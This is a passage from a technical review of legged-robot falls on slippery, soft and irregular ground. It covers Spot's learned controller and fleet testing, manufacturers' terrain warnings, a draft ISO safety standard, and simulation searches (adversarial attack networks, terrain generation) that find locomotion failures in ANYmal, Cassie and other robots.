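ANYmal itself has walked with a simplified version of another adaptive foot. *Analytical Model and Experimental Testing of the SoftFoot* (2024) reports that the robot slipped less with this foot than with flat or ball-shaped feet in indoor and field tests. Less slipping would help on wet roots but would not keep a robot from sinking.

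### Feeling the ground give way

A robot that cannot see a bog may still detect it through its legs in time to back out. Kadokawa and colleagues trained a wheeled quadruped's policy on terrain collapse and demonstrated it outdoors at a ditch, the edge of a path and two wall edges. The robot retreated after a wheel lost support, but they gave no success rates.

A bog could be a problem if a firm crust at its edge lets the robot walk well in before it sinks. In simulation, the policy succeeded in more than 80 per cent of trials when the ground gave way before the robot had advanced more than 20 cm onto it. It rarely succeeded at the greatest distances tested, probably because too little of the robot was still on firm ground.

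Godon's controller instead keeps the robot walking. It uses joint readings to estimate how soft the ground is and how strongly the mud holds each foot, then shifts the robot's centre of mass accordingly.

Detecting vines by touch is harder. Kirdwichai and Tarapore tested an existing detector that compares each joint's measured torque with the torque expected from the robot's motion. A large difference suggests that something is pulling on the leg. The detector worked on some steady walks, but its true positive rate over the whole dataset was only 17 per cent. It assumes that the trunk moves smoothly, but the trunk often doesn't on rough forest ground.

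### Linking the planner to the controller

Mattamala and colleagues identify the local planner as the main part to improve and recommend linking it more closely to the walking controller. At Evo, the planner monitored progress and could report a waypoint as unreachable, so that the system chose another. This helps at a thicket, where the robot can turn round, but in a bog a lack of progress may become apparent only when the robot can no longer move.

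A closer link would let the planner react to unusual leg motion while the robot can still reverse. Jin and colleagues' navigation policy reacts this way to pits missing from the map, but nobody appears to have tested this in a bog, where the foot sinks gradually and then sticks.

### Choosing speed and gait from images

A robot could also adjust how it walks to the type of terrain it sees. *Learning to Walk in the Wild from Terrain Semantics* (Yang, 2022) describes an early Google system that does this on the Unitree A1. A neural network, trained on less than 30 minutes of driving by a human operator, chose a speed from camera images. A hand-written rule then chose the gait for that speed, and a model predictive controller moved the legs. Because only the choice of speed was learned, the system's record is not evidence about learned walking controllers.

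The robot walked at 1.4 m/s on asphalt and 1 m/s on gravel, but slowed to 0.5 m/s in deep grass, where it lifted its feet high to keep them from catching. It completed a 460-metre trail in 9.6 minutes, whereas versions that did not adapt were much slower or unable to finish safely. By September 2022 it had walked more than 6 km outdoors without a failure. A person steered throughout, so the robot did not have to recognize ground that it should avoid.

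Later systems add other senses or estimate physical properties. *CROSS-GAiT* (2024) combines images with joint and inertial readings to set step height and how far the legs spread. It classified terrain correctly in 98 per cent of its test data, but this is little evidence of how it would handle a bog that looks like one of the familiar terrain types. *Spectral Signature Mapping from RGB Imagery for Terrain-Aware Navigation* (2025) predicts friction from images and passes it to a model-based controller. Using this system, a Unitree Go1 walked from rubber onto an oiled whiteboard and back.

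Yang's rule for choosing a gait from speed alone looks too simple. In *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion*, Bellegarda and Ijspeert (2026) trained a policy to use eleven gaits on varied terrain. The best gait depended on the terrain, the speed and the measure of performance, and each gait was best in at least one combination. The gait that saves a forest robot the most energy could therefore differ from the one that best prevents falls.

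## Industrial sites: Spot's fleet and its learned controller

Inspection robots repeat the same routes for months, so a manufacturer can collect far more walking hours on industrial sites than researchers can in a forest. Boston Dynamics' quadruped Spot works in factories, mines and nuclear plants. By March 2024, the fleet had walked more than 250,000 km and was adding nearly 40,000 km every three months. Boston Dynamics published these figures in *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which explains how the company added a learned policy to Spot's model-based walking controller.

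Spot covered most of that distance under the older controller, because the learned policy had only just reached customers, so the mileage is weak evidence about learned walking. The company's account of how it tests a controller before release is more useful evidence.

### From many predictive controllers to one

The older system ran many model predictive controllers at once. In less than a millisecond, it evaluated dozens of predictions of the robot's motion, each with a different plan for the next steps. The plans accounted for the robot's state, the roughness of the terrain and any obstacles. The system then scored the predictions, and the robot followed the highest-scoring one.

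Boston Dynamics states that Spot's older system achieved a mean time between falls of "hundreds of hours", but gives no equivalent figure for the new one. The company also does not define a fall or say whether the hours include time spent standing still.

Running so many predictions used a lot of computing power and energy. The scoring system was also hard to change safely, because adjusting it to prevent one kind of fall could make the robot choose worse steps elsewhere.

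With software release 4.0, Boston Dynamics moved Spot to a hybrid of a learned policy and model predictive control. The policy handles the part of the walking strategy that engineers found hard to program, and the existing model-based controller does the rest. Spot no longer runs several predictive controllers in parallel, which implies that the policy now makes choices the scoring system used to make. The hybrid differs from the fully learned research policy that Miller and colleagues ran over soapy plexiglass.

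Boston Dynamics trained the policy in more than a million simulations with randomly varied stair dimensions, terrain roughness and ground friction. It rewarded the policy for following navigation commands without falling or bumping the robot's body into things.

Boston Dynamics acknowledges that the hybrid controller inherits most of the limitations of the predictive controller's model, including the assumption that steps repeat in a regular rhythm. An experimental version without that assumption climbed boxes more than 70 cm high, whereas the company's *Spot* product page lists a maximum step height of 30 cm.

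The model could also assume more grip than a slippery floor provides. The predictive controller may then push too hard sideways, even if the policy has chosen a sensible step. An investigator would have to check both the policy and the controller after a fall, which is one reason to keep Spot's record separate from that of fully learned controllers.

### The edge of a containment area

The company names one difficult place at a customer's site, where Spot's inspection route crosses the raised edge of a liquid-containment area. The edge keeps spilled liquid from spreading, and the robot has to step over it without tripping, on a floor that may be wet or greasy.

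Stepping over the edge and keeping a grip on the floor make conflicting demands. Suppose a foot lands a distance x ahead of the hip, the hip is at height h, and the leg pushes along the straight line between them. The foot then needs

μ ≥ x / h

to stay in place. With the hip 50 cm above the floor, a foot 5 cm ahead needs a friction coefficient of 0.1, and a foot 15 cm ahead needs 0.3. A long step clears the edge comfortably but could slide on grease. A short step needs less grip but leaves the toe closer to the edge. A controller can reduce the sideways force by using the hip motors to direct the push more vertically, but it has to know that the floor is slippery.

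The robot's cameras cannot show that, and grease is more likely here than elsewhere on the route because containment areas collect leaks. Boston Dynamics does not report a fall at this site or say how often Spot crosses the edge. The combination of edge and grease is therefore a potential triggering condition in SOTIF terms.

### Lowering friction until the robot fails

Before engineers put a new policy on a real robot, they run it through many parallel simulations of increasing difficulty. In one test, they lower the friction coefficient to find the slipperiest ground the robot can cross reliably.

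A friction sweep could start with a thousand simulated robots crossing a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.6. If nearly all of them succeeded, engineers would repeat the test at 0.5, then 0.4, until the success rate dropped below a chosen threshold. Running the old and new controllers through the same sweep would show which one can cross more slippery floors. Boston Dynamics has not published its threshold or the lowest coefficient at which Spot passed.

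That friction coefficient would depend on the movement as well as the controller. Stopping from 1 m/s in half a second requires a coefficient of about 0.2, so a failure to do it at 0.1 would show only that the command was impossible. Tests on uniformly slippery floors would also miss the step from a dry floor onto oil, which needs a separate test.

The engineers also check that the new policy improves in specific scenarios and still matches the existing controller in hundreds of others that the controller already handles well. This guards against a policy that raises its average score but does worse in a rare condition.

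Comparing hundreds of scenarios produces some false alarms. If a statistical test wrongly shows a change 5 per cent of the time, about 15 of 300 scenarios will seem to have changed even when the controller is identical. Engineers can easily rerun those 15 many times in simulation, but the same check could take months on real robots.

### Two thousand hours a week

A policy that passes in simulation goes to a test fleet of real Spots. These robots run day and night, for a combined 2,000-plus hours a week. They walk indoors and outdoors, on various stairs and floor materials, and in simulated weather. Software tracks their performance, and the robots upload logs for engineers to review.

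Suppose a robot falls once every 400 hours on average, a figure chosen only to fit "hundreds of hours". The fleet would then produce about five falls a week for engineers to study. A single laboratory robot that walked ten hours a week would fall about once every 40 weeks.

The fleet's fall counts can also reveal an improvement quickly. At five falls a week, chance alone would produce a week with two or fewer about one time in eight, so one good week is weak evidence of improvement. Over four weeks, the expected number is 20, and chance alone would produce ten or fewer only about one time in ninety. A controller that halved the fall rate would therefore probably stand out within a month or two.

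ANYmal's hour in Louisville was only enough to rule out rates above 1.7 falls per operating hour. If Spot's fleet ran for a combined 1,200 hours or so without a fall, which would take a little over four days, that would rule out a rate above one fall per 400 hours. These figures compare only the amount of evidence, because the Louisville course was unfamiliar to the robots, while a test fleet repeats ground that its engineers chose.

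When a physics simulator can reproduce a fall, engineers recreate it and add it to either the training set or the evaluation set. A policy trained on a particular greasy edge may succeed there without getting better at greasy edges in general, so an edge kept out of training is a fairer test of general improvement. Boston Dynamics does not say what proportion of falls goes into each set.

The company releases the policy to customers after it has run for thousands of hours in simulation and on robots. Each cycle turns some unknown hazardous scenarios into known ones, but only if a robot has encountered them and someone has understood why it fell.

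### Falls that never enter the training set

The loop misses falls that the simulator cannot reproduce. Boston Dynamics does not list these falls, but mud is a likely cause, because training simulators have no good model of how it grips a rising foot. A loose cable that tightens around a knee or a film of oil that thins as the robot walks through it would also be hard to reproduce.

Falls that cannot be recreated in the simulator make up a growing share of the remaining falls as the policy improves. Suppose that a fleet has five falls a week, that four of them can be recreated, and that each round of retraining halves the number of those four. After three rounds, they happen once every two weeks. The fall that cannot be recreated still happens once a week and makes up two-thirds of the total. The overall rate has dropped from 5 falls a week to 1.5, but further training in the same simulator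 would reduce it by at most another third.

Engineers can still act on such a fall by improving the simulator, changing the foot, or telling customers to keep the robot off that kind of ground. The loop also misses surfaces absent from the test sites, however accurate the simulator is. A customer's unusual floor coating might cause no falls in the test fleet only because no test robot has walked on it.

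Boston Dynamics reports that Spot became less likely to fall after the change, "even on extremely slick or irregular surfaces", both in the company's own fleet and at customers' sites. The company shows before-and-after videos but gives no numbers. The reported improvement is credible because a much worse controller would quickly be noticed in a fleet of this size. The size of the improvement is unknown, as is the policy's share of it, since a software release can include other changes.

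### One average for every floor

Boston Dynamics also gives no fall rate by surface, and a fleet-wide average can be badly misleading for a particular site. If a hypothetical robot fell once per 1,000 hours on dry floors and once per 10 hours on wet ones, an average over both would understate how often it falls at a site where the floors are always wet.

| Share of time on wet floors | Average time between falls | Share of falls on wet floors |
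|---|---|---|
| 2% | 336 hours | 67% |
| 20% | 48 hours | 96% |

The same robot with the same controller could go "hundreds of hours" between falls at the first site but would fall once every two days of continuous walking at the second. A buyer with wet floors needs the rate on wet floors, ideally as falls per crossing of a particular hazard. The same applies to any comparison with ANYbotics' ANYmal or with a site operator's own records.

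Even a low fall rate produces many falls across a large fleet. Before Spot had its learned policy, IEEE Spectrum's *Agility Robotics and Boston Dynamics share their thoughts on falling bots* reported that 1,100 Spots were in use and that falls had become more frequent and more visible. If each of those robots walked for one hour a day and fell once per 400 hours, the fleet would have about 19 falls a week. Boston Dynamics' *Guidelines for Robust Payload Design* advises designers of add-on equipment to assume that the robot might fall on its side while walking.

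### Ground that Spot's manuals warn about

The fullest list of ground hazards is in Boston Dynamics' *Spot User Guide* for release 2.0, which predates the learned policy.

| Condition | Warning or limit in release 2.0 |
|---|---|
| Stairs | Steps should meet US building codes, typically 18 cm high and 25–28 cm deep. Avoid stairs with open sides or people below. |
| Slopes | Stay within 30 degrees, uphill or downhill. |
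| Cliff edges | Spot cannot detect them and may walk off. Block them with guardrails or safety netting. |
| Slippery surfaces | Spot may fall. Examples include ice, wet grass, and surfaces made slippery by sand, dust or liquid. |
| Mesh, netting and ladders lying on their side | Avoid them, because they can trap a leg. |
| Cords | Spot cannot detect that its legs are entangled, and may trip. |
| Unstable objects under 30 cm high | Spot may step on them and fall. |
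| Lifts, escalators, vehicles and boats | Spot can become unstable on a moving surface. |

Several entries depend on the state of the ground rather than its type. Grass is acceptable when dry but not when wet. Packed sand is acceptable, but a sprinkling of sand on a hard floor can make Spot fall. Someone surveying a site on a dry day could therefore approve a route that is outside the operational design domain after rain.

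The slope limit is also incomplete without a friction value. Standing on a 30-degree slope requires a friction coefficient of at least 0.58, almost six times what oiled vinyl provides. The user guide gives no minimum, but MiR's *Evaluate environment*, a guide for wheeled robots, specifies a range of 0.60 to 0.80 between the floor and the drive wheels. A site manager can measure this friction, although a walking robot would need its own figure because its feet load the floor differently.

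Several of the limits stayed in place after the controller changed. The current product page lists a maximum slope of 30 degrees. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Specifications* refers operators to another article, *Nominal Operating Environments for Spot*, for the ground and weather the robot is designed for. Emesent, which makes scanning equipment for Spot, still tells operators in its *Limitations & Safety* guide to avoid slippery surfaces, wet grass and ice, advice it based on Boston Dynamics' documentation for automatic missions.

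Boston Dynamics' *Spot Arm Safety and Operations Manual* (2025) applies to software 4.1 and later, so it covers robots released after the learned policy was introduced. It is for Spots with an arm, which can also upset the robot's balance when it reaches or lifts. The manual lists causes of instability that include lubricants and other slippery materials that site management has not detected and removed, ground weakened by construction or excavation, surfaces that tilt or float, and undetected damage such as a broken pipe. It requires anyone who plans to use the arm to carry out a risk assessment that considers walking surfaces, slopes, stairs and condensation.

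This makes people responsible for finding the oil. That is sensible because the robot cannot see it, but it works only if someone inspects the floor between missions. Inspection robots are often most useful where nobody goes, and a leak there can remain unnoticed the longest.

Boston Dynamics announced improved performance on slippery surfaces in release 2.0, but the user guide for that release warns against them. Before introducing the learned policy, the company had also added a low crawl for slippery floors, in which Spot moves one leg at a time, according to the Institution of Mechanical Engineers. Each change may have reduced falls without making ice safe.

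Some newer features address other items in the table. Boston Dynamics' *Put It in Context with Visual Foundation Models* explains that Spot builds a map from camera depth data and uses the map's geometry to decide where it can step. The company later added AI models that recognize objects as well as shapes. According to Robotics 24/7's *Boston Dynamics releases updates for Spot robot dog, Orbit fleet management software*, robots with an extra computer can now detect and avoid wires and ladders. This should reduce entanglement, but telling wet concrete from greasy concrete is harder than recognizing a wire.

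Gaps in the floor remain a concern. In *Enhancing Spot's Stability on Challenging Terrain*, Osedea, which installs Spot at customers' sites, describes a narrow passage with floor grates whose bars ran across the robot's path. Osedea worried that Spot could step between two bars and stumble into sensitive equipment, or get a foot stuck if a bar bent. ANYmal's foot got stuck in a railway track in much the same way. Osedea identified this risk beforehand and reports no fall, so the grates count as a potential triggering condition.

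### When stopping causes the fall

On stairs and slopes, a safety function can make the robot fall. In release 2.0, Spot sits down if it loses its wireless connection for 3 seconds and turns off its motors after 8 seconds. This is safe on a flat floor, but Boston Dynamics warns that on a staircase the robot may slide or fall as it tries to sit. The triggering condition is then a lost signal combined with stairs that the robot might otherwise have climbed without difficulty.

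An emergency stop has a similar effect. It cuts motor power, and the robot collapses because its joints do not lock. On a slope it may then slide downhill, as the 2025 arm manual also warns. Boston Dynamics tells people to stay at least 2 metres away while Spot is operating and never to stand below it. The older guide restricts self-righting to flat surfaces that are not slippery, which rules it out on slopes.

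If a robot behaves abnormally while climbing stairs autonomously, Lenovo instead tells the operator to switch to manual control, steer the robot back to the centre of the staircase and guide it to level ground. This avoids a collapse, but it works only if the operator is close enough, reacts quickly enough and is still connected to the robot.

Rainbow Robotics, another quadruped maker, warns in its *Operating environment requirements* that the robot may fall on steep slopes, rough terrain or slippery surfaces. The company's performance claims and warranty apply only when the recommended conditions are met. A buyer who sees a robot cross rubble in a demonstration should therefore check whether the manual's recommended conditions include rubble.

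### A draft standard for robots that balance

There is no common rule yet for which ground conditions manufacturers should test. The closest attempt for industrial sites is ISO/CD 25785-1, described in ISO's *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. In June 2026 it was a committee draft at stage 30.20, so consultation had begun and its requirements could still change. DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* lists a project, begun on 9 January 2026, to adopt it as a European standard with the same scope.

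The draft applies to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. Like SOTIF, it covers reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. Its scope includes ground of varying elevation, such as slopes and steps. A planned second part will cover integrating robots into particular applications, and many of the questions about a site's own floors are likely to arise there.

The draft does not cover hazards from severe conditions (such as extreme climates and freezers), underground use, or nuclear, corrosive or potentially explosive environments. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under human control.

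These exclusions rule out some of the places where legged robots are most useful. The Louisville course was underground, and Boston Dynamics cites a frozen arctic mine and the decommissioning of a nuclear plant as examples of Spot's work. It is less clear whether the published scope covers an icy loading bay in an ordinary winter, because it does not define an extreme climate. The scope would normally cover a greasy containment edge in a factory, but if the spilled liquid were corrosive or gave off explosive vapour, it would not cover the liquid's hazards.

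## Searching for failures in simulation before deployment

Boston Dynamics' friction sweep tests a hazard its engineers already know about. An automated search can also find combinations of conditions that nobody has thought to test. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a second neural network to make ANYmal's learned controllers fall in simulation. One of these controllers was Miki and colleagues' perceptive policy, which ANYmal had used in the Subterranean Challenge.

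### A network trained to cause falls

The attack network can change the velocity command, add an error to the robot's estimate of its own orientation, or apply an outside force. Against Miki's policy, the forces act on the feet and stand for stumbling and slipping. Shi and colleagues used field experience to set realistic limits:

| Disturbance | Limit |
|---|---|
| Velocity command | ±0.5 m/s forwards and sideways, ±0.5 rad/s turning |
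| Orientation error | ±3° in roll, pitch and yaw |
| Force on the feet | ±15 N |

Each disturbance could change by at most a tenth of its maximum per control step, so it took at least 0.2 seconds to build up from zero to its maximum. These conditions are mild, since a force of 15 N is about 3 per cent of the weight of a 50 kg robot and a 3° error makes level ground seem like a 5 per cent slope. The researchers measured a peak error of almost 3° in ANYmal's orientation estimate on a flat indoor floor, compared with motion-capture data.

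The attack network learns by reinforcement learning, like a walking policy, but its reward at each time step favours instability:

r = −alive + c₁ g_z + c₂ (ω_x² + ω_y²) + c₃ Σ max(0, |τ_j| / τ_limit,j − 1)

The value of "alive" is 1 until the robot falls, so an early fall scores best. The term g_z is −1 when the robot stands upright and increases as it tips over. The speeds ω_x and ω_y measure how fast the body rolls and pitches, and the last term counts joint torques above their limits. These extra terms reward the network for bringing the robot close to a fall before it causes one. Shi and colleagues also tried reversing the walking policy's own reward, which made the robot walk badly but did not make it fall.

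Left unrestricted, the network tends to flip between the largest positive and negative disturbances, which real errors rarely do. The researchers therefore subtract a smoothness penalty during training:

λ Π ‖W_i‖

Here W_i is the matrix of weights in layer i, ‖W_i‖ is its largest row sum of absolute values, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The product limits how sharply the output can respond to the input. For example, if the product is 2 and each sensor reading changes by at most 0.1, each disturbance can change by at most 0.2.

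### Random pushes and learned pushes

Shi and colleagues compared this search with random pushes on a simple blind policy, which walked at 0.4 m/s on flat ground. The forces acted on the trunk and could reach 100 N along each horizontal axis. The random tests used constant pushes, pushes that changed every two seconds, maximum-strength pushes in random directions, and short impacts. None caused a failure in 1,000 trials, whereas the attack network made the robot fall every time.

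The two results are compatible. A thousand trials without a failure suggest that random pushes cause failures less than about 0.3 per cent of the time. The attack network uses the robot's state to time each push to do the most harm, so its 100 per cent success rate does not estimate how often the robot would fall in service.

The result weakens the evidence from fixed stress tests. *SafeMind* (2026), which describes a quadruped control framework with explicit safety constraints, reports no failures in 200 trials where friction suddenly dropped below 0.1. A drop at a worse moment in the stride, or during a turn, might still have caused a fall.

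People were not much better than random pushes at finding the weakness. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the simulated robot by using a joystick to push it and change its commands. Three succeeded, with average attack times between 4.0 and 11.5 seconds. An attack network that was limited to five changes a second and had no access to the joint readings took 1.38 seconds.

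A policy trained with random pushes of up to 100 N still fell under learned attacks, but it took stronger forces to make it fall than to make a policy trained without random pushes fall.

Miki's policy was harder to topple. Within the limits in the table, no single kind of disturbance made the robot fall, but any two kinds together did. *SafeFall* (2025), a study of falling humanoids, likewise reports that in its team's experience, real falls usually combine several factors, such as a foot slip during a control delay.

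The attack network also used the terrain. On simulated stairs, it turned the robot towards the edge before tipping it over, whereas on flat ground it attacked at once.

### Two degrees and three degrees on the real ANYmal

The researchers could not reproduce the foot forces accurately outside the simulator, so they attacked the real ANYmal with only false orientation readings and changed commands. As in simulation, the robot kept its balance on flat ground with orientation errors of up to 2° but lost it when the limit was raised to 3°. The researchers stopped the test before the robot hit the floor.

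This is good evidence that the simulator did not create the weakness. It does not show how often the weakness matters, because software inserted the errors in a carefully chosen order. ANYmal's own estimator can produce errors almost as large, but it may never produce them in that order while the command changes in the same way.

### Retraining, and a push from the other side

Shi and colleagues then retrained Miki's policy, replacing the usual random disturbances with the learned attack in 5 per cent of cases. They kept the share low because frequent attacks can make a policy too cautious. A new attack network could not make the retrained policy fall, even with orientation errors of up to 5°. The real robot also withstood this attack while an operator pushed it.

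Retraining had little effect on normal walking, changing the average error in following commands by less than 0.01 m/s on each of four terrains. On a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, the original policy quickly lost its balance when disturbed, while the retrained one recovered better. These two tests are the most direct evidence that training against forces can help on difficult ground, but the researchers do not give success rates for them.

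An experiment on the simple blind policy shows the limits of retraining. In the first round, the attack network could push the robot's trunk to only one side. The researchers retrained the policy against those pushes, then let a new network push to either side. The robot fell again, mostly when pushed in the direction the first network could not use.

The same thing can happen without such a restriction. Another blind policy had been trained only with pushes close to the front-to-back direction, so it was weak on both sides. The first attack network found the weakness on one side, and retraining fixed only that side, so the other side needed a second round of attack and retraining. Shi and colleagues explain that each search tends to settle on a single strategy. They found other failures, such as the trunk hitting a leg, by changing the weights in the attack reward.

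A search that finds no failures is therefore weak evidence of safety. The attack that used the reversed walking reward also found no fall, although an attack using another reward found one in the same policy.

### Forces in place of terrain

Force searches can find a functional insufficiency without identifying the ground that would trigger it. Suppose a 50 kg robot trots with about 250 N on each of two feet, and its motion requires a sideways force of 50 N from each. If a foot lands on oil with a friction coefficient of 0.1, the floor can supply only 25 N. The 25 N shortfall exceeds the attack's 15 N limit. The shortfall also shrinks if the policy pushes less hard, whereas the attack network can push a foot in any direction, whatever load the foot carries. Mud and sand fit this model even less well, because their resistance depends on how deep and how fast the foot moves.

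The orientation errors are easier to connect to a surface. Shi and colleagues note that they grow on uneven or slippery ground. An oily floor could therefore disturb a foot and corrupt the orientation estimate just as a planner changes the command. Tests of one factor at a time would miss this combination, which is a potential triggering condition. An engineer would still have to test the robot on an oily floor to confirm it.

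Miki's policy also receives a terrain map, which Shi and colleagues did not attack. *Keep on Going* (2025) describes an attack that disturbs the joints of a Unitree G1 humanoid and also scales and shifts the heights in the map used by its perceptive policy. Changing the heights could imitate some of the map errors caused by snow or reflective floors.

### Searching for difficult terrain shapes

*Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (Esquerre-Pourtère, Kim and Park, 2025) searches over terrain shapes. Each simulated terrain is 16 metres long and consists of eight bumps or hollows, which can have flat tops and steep sides. Eight numbers describe each bump or hollow, so the search has 64 parameters.

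To avoid finding the same failure repeatedly, the algorithm sorts terrains by the mixture of problems they cause, such as stumbles, hard impacts and drifting off course. It keeps only the highest-scoring terrain for each mixture. The robot crosses every terrain 20 times, and the score is

f = Σ mean(p_j) − Σ std(p_j) − 2u

where p_j is the penalty for problem j and std is its standard deviation over the 20 runs. If at least one run ends in a collision, u is the share of runs without one; otherwise it is zero. The subtracted terms favour terrains on which the robot fails in the same way each time, which makes the failures easier to study.

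For the two-legged robot Cassie, the search ran for about eight hours on two graphics cards and kept 930 terrains. On 598 of them, the robot's pelvis hit the ground at least once. On one terrain, Cassie turned to one side on a narrow platform, but only if the platform had a particular width. The researchers had not expected this, and tests on ordinary stairs and blocks might never have shown it. A similar search for ANYmal kept 1,129 terrains, including one where the robot straddled an obstacle and repeatedly hit it with a hind leg.

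Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues then retrained both learned controllers in three ways. The table gives success rates in simulation.

| Robot and test terrain | Retrained on hand-made terrain | Half hand-made, half difficult random | Half hand-made, half found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassie, hand-made | 99.7% | 98.4% | 99.9% |
| Cassie, difficult random | 92.8% | 98.2% | 99.0% |
| Cassie, found by search | 74.3% | 87.6% | 95.7% |
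| ANYmal, hand-made | 97.1% | 97.6% | 98.0% |
| ANYmal, difficult random | 86.5% | 95.4% | 97.6% |
| ANYmal, found by search | 59.8% | 87.6% | 91.4% |

For ANYmal, difficult random terrain provided most of the benefit. It raised success by 27.8 percentage points on the test terrains found by the search, and the search added another 3.8 points. The search helped Cassie more, adding 8.1 points. A trial counted as a success unless the trunk or pelvis hit something, so a robot that got stuck without falling also passed.

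The researchers acknowledge that some of the terrains are unrealistic and that others may be impossible for a robot to cross. They did not test a real robot, so all these terrains are only potential triggering conditions.

### Terrain written from failures

Parameswaran, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FCTS*, use a language model to write new training terrain. They run 512 simulated quadrupeds over each test terrain to find where the policy most often stops. The language model receives the robot's tilt, the reason for the failure, images and a height map of the surrounding 8 by 8 metres. It then writes code for one terrain that reproduces the problem, one that varies it and one that combines both.

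The policy trains on an equal mix of this new terrain and earlier terrain so that it does not forget what it has learned. A tree search selects which version of the policy to train next, allowing about 25 training runs in 24 hours.

The researchers tested the method on simulated copies built from scans of two real sites. They compared it with a policy trained on hand-designed obstacles and with language-model methods that use only overall performance as feedback.

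| Route | Best other method | FCTS |
|---|---|---|
| Debris, easy | 31.5% | 84.0% |
| Debris, medium | 28.4% | 85.8% |
| Debris, hard | 14.9% | 44.7% |
| Debris, very hard | 0.8% | 11.4% |
| Exposed beams, medium | 25.0% | 10.2% |
| Exposed beams, hard | 23.8% | 27.7% |

Information about where the robot failed evidently helped on debris, but not reliably on beams. FCTS also keeps many versions of the policy and selects the one that does best on the scan of the target site. This selection is reasonable for a customer who has a scan, but it probably makes the results better than they would be on an unscanned site. A physical Spot running a fully learned FCTS policy crossed a pallet and a block and went down some stairs, but Parameswaran and colleagues do not report a success rate.

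### Hard terrain is not always good training

A generator that is good at causing failures can be bad at producing terrain for training. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) compared 14 ways of choosing training terrain for blind policies on five simulated quadrupeds. One method, PAIRED, trains a generator to build terrain on which one policy does much better than another, which is meant to exclude terrain that no policy could cross.

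On fairly easy random terrain, the Unitree Go1 succeeded in 28.9 per cent of trials after PAIRED training, 34.9 per cent after training on uniformly random terrain, and 62.3 per cent after training with an ordinary terrain curriculum. PAIRED was among the best methods only on Spot, where the success rates of all 14 methods on this kind of terrain were within 3.8 percentage points of each other. It may be better to search for failures and then train on them with a gradual curriculum.

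Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion*, keep the ordinary curriculum but change how often each condition appears. Their method, developed at ANYbotics, trains a network to predict future tilting, folded legs and contacts with the thigh or lower leg. Training then uses conditions with high predicted risk more often and replays random events, such as disturbances, from risky episodes.

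The best evidence that this kind of retraining works comes from tests on real robots. On a staircase, the explosion-safe ANYmal X hit its shanks in 33 of 50 trials with the standard policy and in none with the new one. ANYmal D crossed a 25 cm open step 300 times with each training method. It hit its shanks in 10.7 per cent of crossings with the new method, 25.7 per cent with the standard one, and 29.0 per cent with a method that favoured terrain on which the policy was improving.

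However, the robot scuffed its feet on the open step about twice as often as with that last method. The risk prediction did not include foot contact, so training did not target scuffing. As with the one-sided pushes, retraining fixed only what the researchers had chosen to measure. Ovinnikov and colleagues leave actively searching for new failure conditions to future work.

ANYbotics has already used automated search in product development, though to vary obstacles rather than the ground. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that moves and resizes obstacles until ANYmal comes close to hitting them. One experimental navigation algorithm succeeded in 40.3 per cent of the resulting tests, and another in 71.2 per cent. The search had generated these tests to make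 the first algorithm fail, so they favour the second. Comparing walking controllers on terrain generated to make one of them fail could introduce the same bias.

### When the simulator is wrong

A search can find failures that are caused by errors in the simulator and would never happen on a real robot. It can also miss real failures. On basalt, for example, Kamohara and colleagues' rigid-ground policy succeeded in simulation but failed on the real robot.

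Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, correct the simulator with a few real tests. A small network trained on those tests predicts how badly the real robot will do in nearby scenarios. The method then adjusts the average prediction using extra simulations:

estimate = mean(real prediction) + β [mean(extra simulations) − mean(paired simulations)]

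The paired simulations cover the same scenarios as the predictions. The factor β depends on how closely the two agree, and drops to zero if the simulator is uninformative. The method selects scenarios with high estimated risk that differ from those already tested.

The method combined 2,000 simulated runs with 30 real ones on a Unitree Go2. About 60 per cent of the real tests exceeded the failure threshold, compared with 50 per cent for an established search method. About 20 per cent were severe failures, while the established method found no severe failures. The experiment was repeated only once, and it varied velocity commands rather than the ground. A search over surfaces would be slower, because someone would have to prepare each floor.

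Real data can also help fix a policy. In *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026), a policy trained with ordinary randomization failed every real trial on oiled plastic. The researchers collected about 30 minutes of data on the real robot, used it to correct a learned model of the robot's motion, and retrained the policy in that model. The retrained policy succeeded in all five trials. This method does not replace a search for failures, because someone must first identify the oil as a problem.

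None of these terrain searches looks for dangerous friction or soil, although Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues propose adding friction and stiffness. *GenTe* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2025) generates ground with sinking soil and water resistance, but uses it to train bipeds, not to search for failures. Friction would be easier to add because ordinary simulators can already vary it, whereas adding mud would first require a better simulator.
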